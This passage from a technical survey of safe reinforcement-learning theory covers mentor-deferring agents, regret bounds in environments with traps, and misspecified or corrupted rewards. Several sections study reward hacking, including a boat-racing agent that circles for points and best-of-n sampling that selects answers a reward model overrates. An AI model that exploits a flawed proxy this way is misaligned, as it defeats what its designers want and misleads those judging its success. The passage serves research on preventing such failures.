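Cohen and colleagues proved that agents which keep trying everything end up destroyed or incapacitated, and then proposed an agent called Mentee. It considers every computable environment, so it doesn't need a finite list. It has one probability distribution over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. At each step, it calculates how much these distributions would be likely to change if the mentor acted for the next few steps. The larger this expected information gain, the more likely Mentee is to defer to the mentor. Otherwise, it maximizes expected reward according to its beliefs.

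With probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring goes to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's from the same position. The proof uses the fact that Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite. If Mentee kept deferring with some fixed probability, it would gain infinite information, which is impossible. Once the mentor has little left to teach it, Mentee can accurately predict how well the mentor's policy would do, and it would switch to that policy if its own were worse.

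The mentor doesn't have to be skilled, but the system's operators have to trust the mentor not to cause the harm they are worried about. Even then, only the exploration is safe, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself while acting on a mistaken belief.

They tested Mentee on a 10×10 grid that contained walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and an agent that entered a trap received −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor while deferring to it on only about 6.7% of steps. Mentee also earned more than three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, which explored until they fell into traps. The test was favourable to Mentee because it knew from the start what a square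 could contain and its list of possible mentors included the real one.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses the danger that remains when the agent acts on its own beliefs. The paper's pessimistic agent collects world models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's expected value under these models is sufficiently higher than its own policy's worst-case value.

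Suppose the agent assigns 96% probability to a model in which a drug cures the patient and 4% to one in which it kills, and an untreated patient yields a reward of ½ per day. With $\beta = 0.95$, the first model's probability exceeds $\beta$, so the agent considers only that model and gives the drug. With $\beta = 0.97$, it must also consider the second model, so it won't give the drug on its own initiative.

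Like Mentee, this agent asks its mentor less and less often and eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Cohen and Hutter also proved that, with a suitable class of models and a high enough $\beta$, the agent will with high probability never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers could not have described the event in advance. The theorem applies to welcome events as well as disasters, so the agent may leave the first use of a new cure to its mentor. Computing the beliefs of either agent is intractable in general, and the theorems about performance hold only in the limit and give no rate of convergence.

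### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, obtained a rate without Bayesian beliefs. They also replaced the sum of rewards with a product. At each step $t$ the learner sees an input $x_t$ and either picks an action $y_t$ or lets the mentor pick. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, if there has been none so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of surviving all $T$ steps, and regret is

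$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$.

Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner has a 0.001 chance of catastrophe at each of a million steps. The ordinary regret, which adds up the shortfalls, is 1,000, or $\sqrt{T}$, which would count as a good result in most of the theory. But the chance of surviving all million steps is $0.999^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about one in $10^{434}$. For a 99% chance of survival, the risk at each step would have to be about one in 100 million.

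Plaut and colleagues require total regret, not just average regret per step, to go to zero as the horizon $T$ grows. The total can't shrink during a run. The designer sets the algorithm's parameters for a given horizon, and a longer horizon requires more caution from the first step. The learner never observes payoffs and learns only from the mentor's actions, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe has happened, not how likely it was.

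What the mentor does for one input is useful only if it carries over to others. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption about this local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \leq L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The left side is the difference between doing what the mentor would do for $x$ and doing what the mentor did for $x'$. If $L$ is 0.01 per year of age, treating a 61-year-old as the mentor treated a 60-year-old adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

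Even with this assumption, if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1, so there are problems where the mentor is sure to survive and the learner is almost sure not to. In the proof, Plaut and colleagues draw inputs at random from between 0 and 1 and divide this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe everywhere, and the other is slightly dangerous in the middle but harmless at the edges. The safe action can therefore change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, and an answer about one section gives the learner no information about the others.

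With a million steps, 10,000 sections, $L = 1$ and 1,000 questions, the learner has answers for at most 10% of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong on about 45% of steps. A wrong guess has an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the chance of surviving 450,000 of them is about one in 77,000.

The learner is helpless because the mentor's policy could follow any pattern whatsoever. Patterns this unrestricted also defeat learners in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic. Theorists there assume that the right answers come from a class of policies with a limited VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. If the mentor gives one drug to everyone below a certain age and another to everyone above it, the VC dimension is 1, and a few answers narrow down the age. The inputs must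 also be somewhat random, so that an adversary can't keep presenting the hardest case. (A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, makes the randomness unnecessary, but even the age rule has an infinite Littlestone dimension.)

Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues proved that the learner can succeed with a two-part algorithm. The first part is Hedge, a standard method that gives a weight to each candidate policy. The learner asks the mentor at random moments and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. It then draws a policy according to the weights and uses it to propose an action. In the second part, the learner looks up the nearest recorded input for which the mentor took the proposed action. If that input is too far away, the learner asks the mentor.

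Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. When $n$ numbers describe each input, regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions to the mentor is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $n=1$ and a million steps, these rates give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. Including the logarithm in the regret bound raises the 0.01 to about 0.14, before any constants.

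### Three reductions from prediction to reward

A learner can survive and still achieve nothing, like the doctor who never gives the drug. Plaut and colleagues ended their paper with the open problem of whether regret on reward and the number of questions to the mentor can both be sublinear in an MDP with traps and no resets.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a learner can avoid irreversible errors by asking a mentor, even with infinitely many states. They define regret as the difference in total reward between the mentor and the learner when each runs separately from the same starting state, so if only the learner enters a trap, all the reward it loses there counts as regret.

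Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier regret bounds on reward for learners with outside help in MDPs with traps, and both assume a finite number of states. One is Kosoy's, and the other is from Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019). *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* lets the learner specify a policy and ask for a rollout, a record of what happens when that policy runs. In a large class of MDPs, regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ and the rollouts need only about $\log T$ transitions in total. But Plaut and colleagues point out that these bounds also depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and in the worst case both become linear in $T$.

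The 2025 proof starts from an easy problem and converts its solution into solutions of harder ones, in three steps called reductions.

In the easiest problem, the learner predicts the mentor's action at every step and then sees the actual action. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class of VC dimension $d$, a standard algorithm makes about $d\log T$ mistakes. The first reduction runs this algorithm on a random sample of about $k$ steps, and the learner asks the mentor only at those steps. Mistakes are about as frequent outside the sample as inside it, so the total is at most about $T/k$ times the number in the sample, or $(T/k)\,d\log k$.

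The second reduction turns a learner that makes few mistakes into one that takes little risk by adding the distance check. The learner follows its prediction only if the mentor took the same action in a recorded state at most a distance $\varepsilon$ away. Each remaining mistake then adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. The check requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^n$ further questions, because it takes about that many regions of width $\varepsilon$ to fill an $n$-dimensional space.

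**From little danger to high reward.** The third reduction uses the same algorithm and changes only the analysis. The learner can lose reward by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states it visits, or by ending up in worse states. The second kind of loss is harder to bound because one mistake can affect everything that follows.

The proof relies on the learner never seeing payoffs. Its behaviour doesn't depend on them, so the bound on total risk holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoff functions that represent the chance of moving into a particular group of states, so at any step the learner's probability of being in a good group of states is lower than the mentor's by at most the bound on total risk. Over $T$ steps, the lost reward is at most about $T$ times that bound.

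To balance regret against questions, they set $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The number of mistakes is then about $T/k = T^{1/(2n+2)}$. Multiplying by $\varepsilon$ gives a total risk of about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and multiplying by $T$ gives a regret of about

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

The number of questions is of the same order as the regret. For $n=1$ and a million steps, omitting constants and logarithms, the learner asks about 32,000 questions. It makes about 32 mistakes, each with a risk of at most 0.001, so the total risk is about 3% and the regret is about 32,000. Allowing traps doesn't make the exponent worse when the learner has a mentor, since Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs in which every mistake is recoverable.

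A learner would also have an expected regret of about 30,000 if it matched its mentor in 97% of runs and fell into the worst possible trap at the start of the other 3%.

### The cost of dimension

The guarantee weakens quickly as more numbers are needed to describe a state. In the table, the third column gives the order of both the regret and the number of questions, again without constants. The last column gives the number of steps needed for that quantity to fall to 1% of the steps taken.

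| Numbers describing a state | Exponent | After a million steps | Steps needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | $10^{44}$ |

If each input consists of ten numbers, the mentor could be making more than half of the decisions after a million steps. A medical image contains many thousands of numbers, so the bound would be useless over any realistic period for a learner that worked from raw images.

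Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as barely sublinear when $n$ is large and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Part of the difficulty is that the learner starts with no data and learns only by asking the mentor. They expect that existing records could improve the bounds considerably, since the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions.

### What the mentor and the learner must be able to do

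A learner that matches an unsafe mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. This advice is sensible, but it does not weaken the assumption that the mentor is safe. Kosoy's assumption is stricter, because the mentor must avoid traps in every state, including states that only the learner's behaviour would lead to.

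The methods described here ask the mentor to act, so the mentor needs a safe routine but doesn't have to foresee everything that could go wrong. A supervisor who vetoes the learner's unsafe actions would have to foresee much more. Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor might never carry out some complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, yet fail to recognise the danger if a machine began to carry it out.

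The mentor also has to be available. Plaut and colleagues argue that this is realistic where people already work alongside the system, as when a doctor oversees AI surgeons or a backup driver sits in an autonomous car. But counting questions underestimates the mentor's work, because the driver has to stay alert even when the car doesn't ask for help.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain, because mentors can be costly or impractical at scale. Abstaining plays much the same role as the known safe policy in a CMDP. The learner abstains on inputs that look unfamiliar, and its regret is sublinear when the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. If every input is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to explore, and sublinear regret is impossible. The regret bound again gets exponentially worse with the dimension.

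Measuring similarity may be the hardest requirement to meet. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a better encoding of the images would place the two spots far apart, and local generalization would hold for that encoding. The learner only needs to compute the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant one on record, without knowing the encoding or the value of $L$.

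That reply moves the difficulty into the distance measure. To place the two spots far apart, whoever builds the measure must already know that something changes at 3 mm, and perhaps nobody has discovered that. Plaut and colleagues concede that their assumption amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains a major open problem. The size of $L$ also matters, even though the algorithm doesn't use it. If $L$ is 100 instead of 1, the 3% total risk in the one-dimensional example becomes a bound of more than 300%, which guarantees nothing.

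Finally, low regret against the mentor can still mean low reward. Plaut and colleagues defend this comparison as more general than the usual one with an optimal policy, since the mentor may be optimal. But their learner does not use rewards, so it cannot discover that another policy would get more reward than the mentor's. Mentee does use rewards, and on the grid it beat its mentor, which moved at random, although its theorem guaranteed only that it would eventually do as well as the mentor. Kosoy's learner is guaranteed to approach the best policy if the true hypothesis is on its finite list and the mentor sometimes takes the best action.

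## When the reward given to the learner is wrong

The regret bounds in the earlier sections assume that the learner observes the true reward, which expresses what its designers want. In practice the learner often receives a proxy reward, which can differ from the true one. In the implant trials, for example, the six-week measurement would be a proxy for the patient's condition after two years.

### Two arms and two rewards

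Suppose arm A has a mean reward of 0.6 under both the proxy and the true reward, while arm B has a proxy mean of 0.7 and a true mean of 0. A learner with sublinear proxy regret settles on B. From then on, its true regret grows by 0.6 per round, or about 6,000 over 10,000 rounds.

Each round on A adds 0.1 to the proxy regret, and each round on B adds 0.6 to the true regret. Over 10,000 rounds, therefore,

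$$R_{\text{true}} = 6{,}000 - 6\,R_{\text{proxy}}.$$

In this example, an algorithm with lower proxy regret has higher true regret. A learner that picks arms at random has a proxy regret of 500 and a true regret of 3,000. UCB1 would pick arm A about 880 times if the averages held steady, for a proxy regret of 88 and a true regret of about 5,470.

A regret bound holds only for the reward it is stated in, so this doesn't contradict any theorem. More data doesn't help, since the learner would see the same rewards if B really were the better arm. The costs in a constrained MDP can be wrong in the same way.

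Small errors in the proxy reward do limited harm. If every arm's proxy mean is within $\varepsilon$ of its true mean, true regret is at most the proxy regret plus $2\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a million rounds, the extra regret is at most 2,000. The error for arm B is 0.7, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

### When only the model is wrong

Bandit theorists usually use "misspecification" in a different sense. The learner observes the true rewards but wrongly assumes that the expected reward belongs to some class of functions, often linear functions of an action's features. In a drug trial, for example, the learner might assume that the cure rate rises in a straight line with the dose when it actually levels off.

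Suppose some linear function of $d$ features comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expected reward for every action. According to *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), several algorithms then achieve regret of order $d\sqrt{T} + \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T$ over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and a term of order $\varepsilon T$ is unavoidable. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a million rounds, $\varepsilon T$ is 10,000, ten times $\sqrt{T}$.

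The linear term disappears if the model is accurate enough for actions that are close to the best one. Liu and colleagues allow the error for each action to be at most a fraction $\rho$ of that action's shortfall from the best one. Suppose the best dose cures 80% of patients and $\rho$ is 0.2. The model may then be wrong by up to ten percentage points for a dose that cures 30%, but by only 0.4 points for one that cures 78%. If $\rho$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, a suitable algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

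A proxy that met this condition would be safe to optimize. Each arm's proxy shortfall would be at least $1-\rho$ times its true shortfall, so true regret would be at most $1/(1-\rho)$ times the proxy regret. Arm B fails the condition because its error of 0.7 is larger than its true shortfall of 0.6. A designer also can't check the condition from proxy data. Observed rewards can reveal a linear model's errors, but they can't reveal arm B's error, because its rewards average 0.7 however many times the learner pulls it.

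### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies MDPs in which a corruption function turns each state's true reward into the reward the learner observes. Regret depends only on the true reward. One example is a boat-racing game in which a learner collected points by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, and so lost every race.

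They proved that if there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy. The proof resembles the argument about the two drugs. Every environment has a mirror image where a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the learner observes the same thing in both. In the mirror image of the two-arm example, A truly yields 0.4 and B yields 1. A learner that spends a share $b$ of its rounds on B loses $0.6b$ per round in the original and $0.6(1-b)$ in the mirror image, so it loses at least 0.3 per round in one of them. No learner has lower worst-case regret than one that picks arms at random.

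Corrupted rewards can mislead a learner even when it knows that corruption is rare. Suppose there are ten states with true rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The learner can move freely between them or stay in any one, and it knows that at most two of the observed rewards are wrong. If corruption swaps the observed rewards of the best and worst states, the learner stays in the state that looks best and receives 0.1 per step instead of 1.

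Everitt and colleagues proved that a Bayesian learner that maximizes expected *true* reward has the same worst case, unless its prior leaves it with no preference among the states. Once it has seen every state, it will prefer one of them, and that state is the worst in some environment that fits all its observations. A learner with accurate beliefs about which sensors fail could still do well on average.

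Quantilisation limits the damage from a wrong reward by choosing at random among highly rated options. A learner that picked among the five states with the highest observed rewards would average 0.62 per step, though its regret would still be linear.

The problem is hard partly because the learner observes a state's reward only from within that state, so it can't check an inflated reward against other observations. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered learners that can also observe the rewards of other states, for example through a supervisor's evaluations. Suppose at most $q$ states distort what the learner observes there. If the learner can observe every state's reward from more than $2q$ states, a majority vote gives the true reward. Observing each reward from one state known to be reliable is also enough. In either case, sublinear regret is possible again in a communicating MDP.

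The learning phase could be very long. With 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, the bound on its expected length is about $3.5\times10^{17}$ steps, partly because the proof relies on random exploration. Voting also helps only with errors that depend on where the learner is, such as those from a faulty sensor. If every evaluator judges an implant after six weeks, they can all agree on the wrong reward.

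### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward is safe no matter how the learner searches for a better policy. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always or never cleans any given room.

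That proviso is essential. Suppose the robot may also clean the attic on half of all days and do nothing else. This policy has a value of 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen every day has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, so the two rewards now rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues proved that in every MDP, when all randomized policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently, some small change in the frequencies will raise one reward's total and lower the other's. The result still holds when comparing only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. For any finite set of policies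 in which at least two behave differently, however, there are unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward only in giving equal value to some policies it distinguishes.

For regret, this requirement is stricter than necessary. Suppose the proxy values the attic and the bedroom at 1 and the kitchen at 0.1. This proxy is hackable, but a policy's true shortfall is at most ten times its proxy shortfall, so sublinear proxy regret implies sublinear true regret. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

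### Low average error, high regret

Designers often train a reward model on examples instead of writing the reward by hand, and judge the model by its average error. Fluri, Lang and colleagues warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that "low training error does not guarantee low regret".

In the two-arm example, suppose arm B makes up 1% of the training examples, and the model is exactly right about A and wrong by 0.7 about B. Its mean squared error is only 0.0049, but a learner that maximizes the model's reward chooses B every time. In general, if the root mean squared error is $\varepsilon$ and an action makes up a share $p$ of the examples, the error on that action can be as large as $\varepsilon/\sqrt{p}$. Here that is $0.07/0.1 = 0.7$.

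Best-of-$n$ sampling, a common way to improve a language model's answers, has this problem. The system draws $n$ answers from a base model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Suppose 89% of the base model's answers are poor, with a score and a true reward of 0.2; 10% are good, with 0.6 for both; and 1% are misleading, with a score of 0.7 but a true reward of 0.

| Answers sampled | Average score | Average true reward | True regret against a good answer |
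|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Drawing a few more samples raises the chance that one of them is a good answer, but a much larger set will almost certainly also contain a misleading answer that the reward model scores higher.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that regret follows this pattern. For rewards between 0 and 1, and once $n$ is large enough, it is at most of order

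$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n},$$

up to logarithms. Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root mean squared error on the base model's answers. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how rarely the base model behaves like the policy it is compared with, and is 10 for a policy that always gives a good answer. They also proved that on some problems regret really does grow like $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, until it reaches the maximum. Even with the best choice of $n$, the guarantee is of order $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, whereas the best possible rate is $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. The best $n$ also varies from question to question, in ways the designer can't observe.

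Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, attains the best possible rate. It returns an answer $y$ with score $\hat r(y)$ with probability

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter $\beta$ limits how much more likely any answer can become than it was under the base model. In the example, the theorem suggests a $\beta$ of about 0.022. Given enough samples, the method then returns a good answer 87% of the time and a misleading one 13% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.52, and further samples do no harm. When Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while that of their method levelled off.

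The designer still has to choose $\beta$, and the best value depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which are usually unknown. With $\beta = 0.001$, the method in the example would return only misleading answers.

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) adds random noise to the scores before picking the highest, which also hides information about the people whose preferences trained the reward model. With the right amount of noise, regret no longer grows with $n$ and matches the best possible rate. The theorem assumes that the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution, which does not describe rare, large errors like those in the example. In that example, the recommended noise would lead to a misleading answer about 90% of the time. More noise would help, but it would never raise the average true reward above about 0.44.

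### Staying close to familiar behaviour

In the example, the scores and the true rewards have a correlation of 0.85 across the base model's answers, so a designer who looked only at those answers would reasonably trust the reward model. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true value than the base policy. Best-of-n is reward hacking by $n = 100$, because its average true reward has fallen below the base model's 0.238.

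Their main theorem limits how far the true value can fall. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's gain in true value over the base policy and $\tilde\Delta$ its gain in proxy value, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. If the correlation is $r$, then

$$\Delta \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. It becomes very large when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does. For InferenceTimePessimism in the example, the bound guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.19, and the actual gain is 0.28. For a policy that always gives misleading answers, the bound allows a fall of up to 0.25, and the actual fall is 0.24.

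The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy minus a penalty on this divergence. Developers of language models usually penalize differences in how a policy chooses actions, but this penalty can miss small changes that add up. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in a simulator of diabetes treatment whose proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but it eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

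| Training method | Median true reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a $\chi^2$ penalty on action choices | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions visited | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The results with a penalty use whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward. A designer who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way.

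Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead maximize the value under the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. They derived an exact formula for this worst case, which leads to a tighter bound:

$$\Delta \;\geq\; r\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde\Delta^2}.$$

In the example, it guarantees the full gain of 0.28 because, with only three kinds of answer, the correlation allows just two patterns of true reward, and the actual one is the worse of the two.

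Both theorems require that the new policy never do anything the base policy never did. Otherwise, the new policy could take an action whose true reward is arbitrarily bad, because actions the base policy never takes don't affect the correlation. The designer must also know the correlation, and estimating it requires some observations of the true reward. Like the conservative algorithms, these methods protect a known policy's performance, which may be far below the best possible.

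### Learning the reward from people

A policy can approach the best true reward only if the learner gets some information about that reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses human preferences as this information. The method trains a policy on the current reward, collects human comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, adds a correction to the reward to fit those comparisons, and repeats the process. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that people disliked, because proxy rewards usually cause trouble by overvaluing something.

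If people follow the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer one option to another with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$ when its true reward is higher by $x$. If arm A's true reward is 0.6 higher than arm B's, a person would prefer A about 65% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 70 comparisons would then be enough to show with 95% confidence that A is better, which no amount of proxy data could show.

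Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that a variant with extra optimistic exploration has sublinear regret. The theorem covers finite sets of states and actions, and it requires the total true reward to be linear in known features of the learner's behaviour. The bound matches, up to constants, one that Pacchiano and colleagues had proved for learning a reward from preferences alone, so the theory doesn't show that starting with a proxy improves the rate. In experiments, however, repairing a proxy took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons also have to reflect the true reward. If people can't tell misleading answers from good ones, the repaired reward will still favour the misleading ones.

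*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a setting in which a person suggests an arm in each round and a robot, the learner, decides which arm to pull. The person sees the resulting reward, but the robot sees only the suggestions.

If the person already knows what they want and suggests the best arm most often, the robot can pull the arm they suggest most. With two arms whose means differ by 0.2 and a person who suggests the better one 60% of the time, the robot's total expected regret is at most about 10, however long it runs. An ordinary bandit learner's regret has to keep growing logarithmically.

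The same rule can fail badly with a person who is still learning. If they always suggest the arm with the best average so far, an unlucky start can make them stop suggesting the best arm, and the robot then repeats their mistake forever. Chan and colleagues showed that a robot can achieve sublinear regret by also pulling every arm at increasingly long intervals, much as Robbins's rule did. This works if the person suggests the arm with the highest average more often than any other.

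People who do well alone are not always the easiest to help. With success-or-failure rewards, someone who follows win–stay, lose–shift has linear regret when acting alone, but each of their suggestions reveals whether the last pull succeeded. A robot helping them can therefore reconstruct every reward and run the best available bandit algorithm. The robot must know which rule the person follows, or it will misread the suggestions.

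### Mediocre or catastrophic

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that even true regret leaves out an important fact, which is whether the agent made things better or worse than they would have been without it. Suppose the best achievable value is 10 and an agent reaches 5, so its regret is 5. The agent has helped if the value without it would have been 4, but has done harm if that value would have been 8.

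Fluri and colleagues divide regret by the difference between the best and worst achievable values. Marklund and colleagues object that the worst value is what a capable and malicious agent would achieve, whereas the usual concern is an agent that does harm as a by-product of pursuing something else. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value $V^{\varnothing}$ is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, these events follow the probability distribution with the shortest computer program, among those independent of the true reward. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

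$$V \;\leq\; \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}.$$

The worked example is a 48-by-48 grid where the reward is close to 1 near one good cell and close to −1 near one bad cell. Past human effort has brought the state fairly close to the good cell, and without an agent people keep moving it closer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from later improvement. A path unrelated to preferences is as likely to be near the bad cell as the good one, so the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with a value of 3.9 loses half the value people would have had without it, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic.

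Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that nothing that happens on a grid is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, so they turn to the video game Minecraft, where a player might spend years building a city out of blocks. A program that fills the world with random blocks is a few symbols long, and they argue that no program as short could describe a desirable city. The orthogonal value is then roughly the value of losing the city. The argument is informal and depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the perfect city has the shortest description.

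The definition measures the share of a model's value that an agent destroys, so the result depends on what the model includes. Marklund and colleagues give a robot knocking over a vase as an example of harm that is not catastrophic. But in a model that contains only the vase, where random events would leave it intact half the time, breaking it immediately is 1-catastrophic. The definition also fails if the baseline is no better than the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues call such cases contrived, but a patient who will soon die without treatment might be an example.

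Performance is also an expected value, so it has the same weakness as limits on expected cost in CMDPs. If an agent has a 99% chance of reaching a value of 9 and a 1% chance of destroying everything, for a value of 0, its performance is 8.91, which counts as an improvement on a baseline of 8.

Under the definition, whether the damage can be undone also matters only through how long the loss lasts. With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent loss lowers the value only about half a percent more than the same loss lasting 50 steps.

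## Why safety stayed a minority concern in reinforcement learning theory

Plaut and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "nearly all of learning theory" assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. They gave no count, but a rough one is possible from the titles of papers at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), the field's main specialist conference.

### Four years of titles

The titles for 2023 to 2026 come from ML Anthology's *COLT 2024* (2024) and from three pages of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), which publishes the conference's papers. Those pages are *The Thirty Sixth Annual Conference on Learning Theory* (2023), *The Thirty Eighth Annual Conference on Learning Theory* (2025) and *The Thirty Ninth Annual Conference on Learning Theory* (2026). The table leaves out short notes on open problems and is based on titles alone, not abstracts. The fourth column counts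 titles about limits on a learner's decisions, but not titles where "constraint" refers to something else, such as memory or communication.

| Year | Papers | "Regret" in the title | Safety or constraints | Spending budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 160 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 176 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 191 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 691 | 35 | 6 | 2 |

Under 1% of COLT papers are about safety or constraints. That understates the topics' share of the relevant field, because most COLT papers have nothing to do with learning by trial and error. About 70 titles mention bandits, reinforcement learning or MDPs, and four of those (about 6%) also mention safety or constraints. In 2025, the only title containing the word "safely" was about discarding input features from a model.

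No title in the four years mentions traps, irreversible errors or a reward that differs from what the designers want. Papers can address these problems without naming them in their titles. The title of Sriraman and Block's 2026 paper, for example, mentions best-of-n sampling but not the reward-model errors that make it go wrong. Many papers on safe exploration also go to larger, more general conferences, so the count measures only how much safety work reaches the theorists' own meeting.

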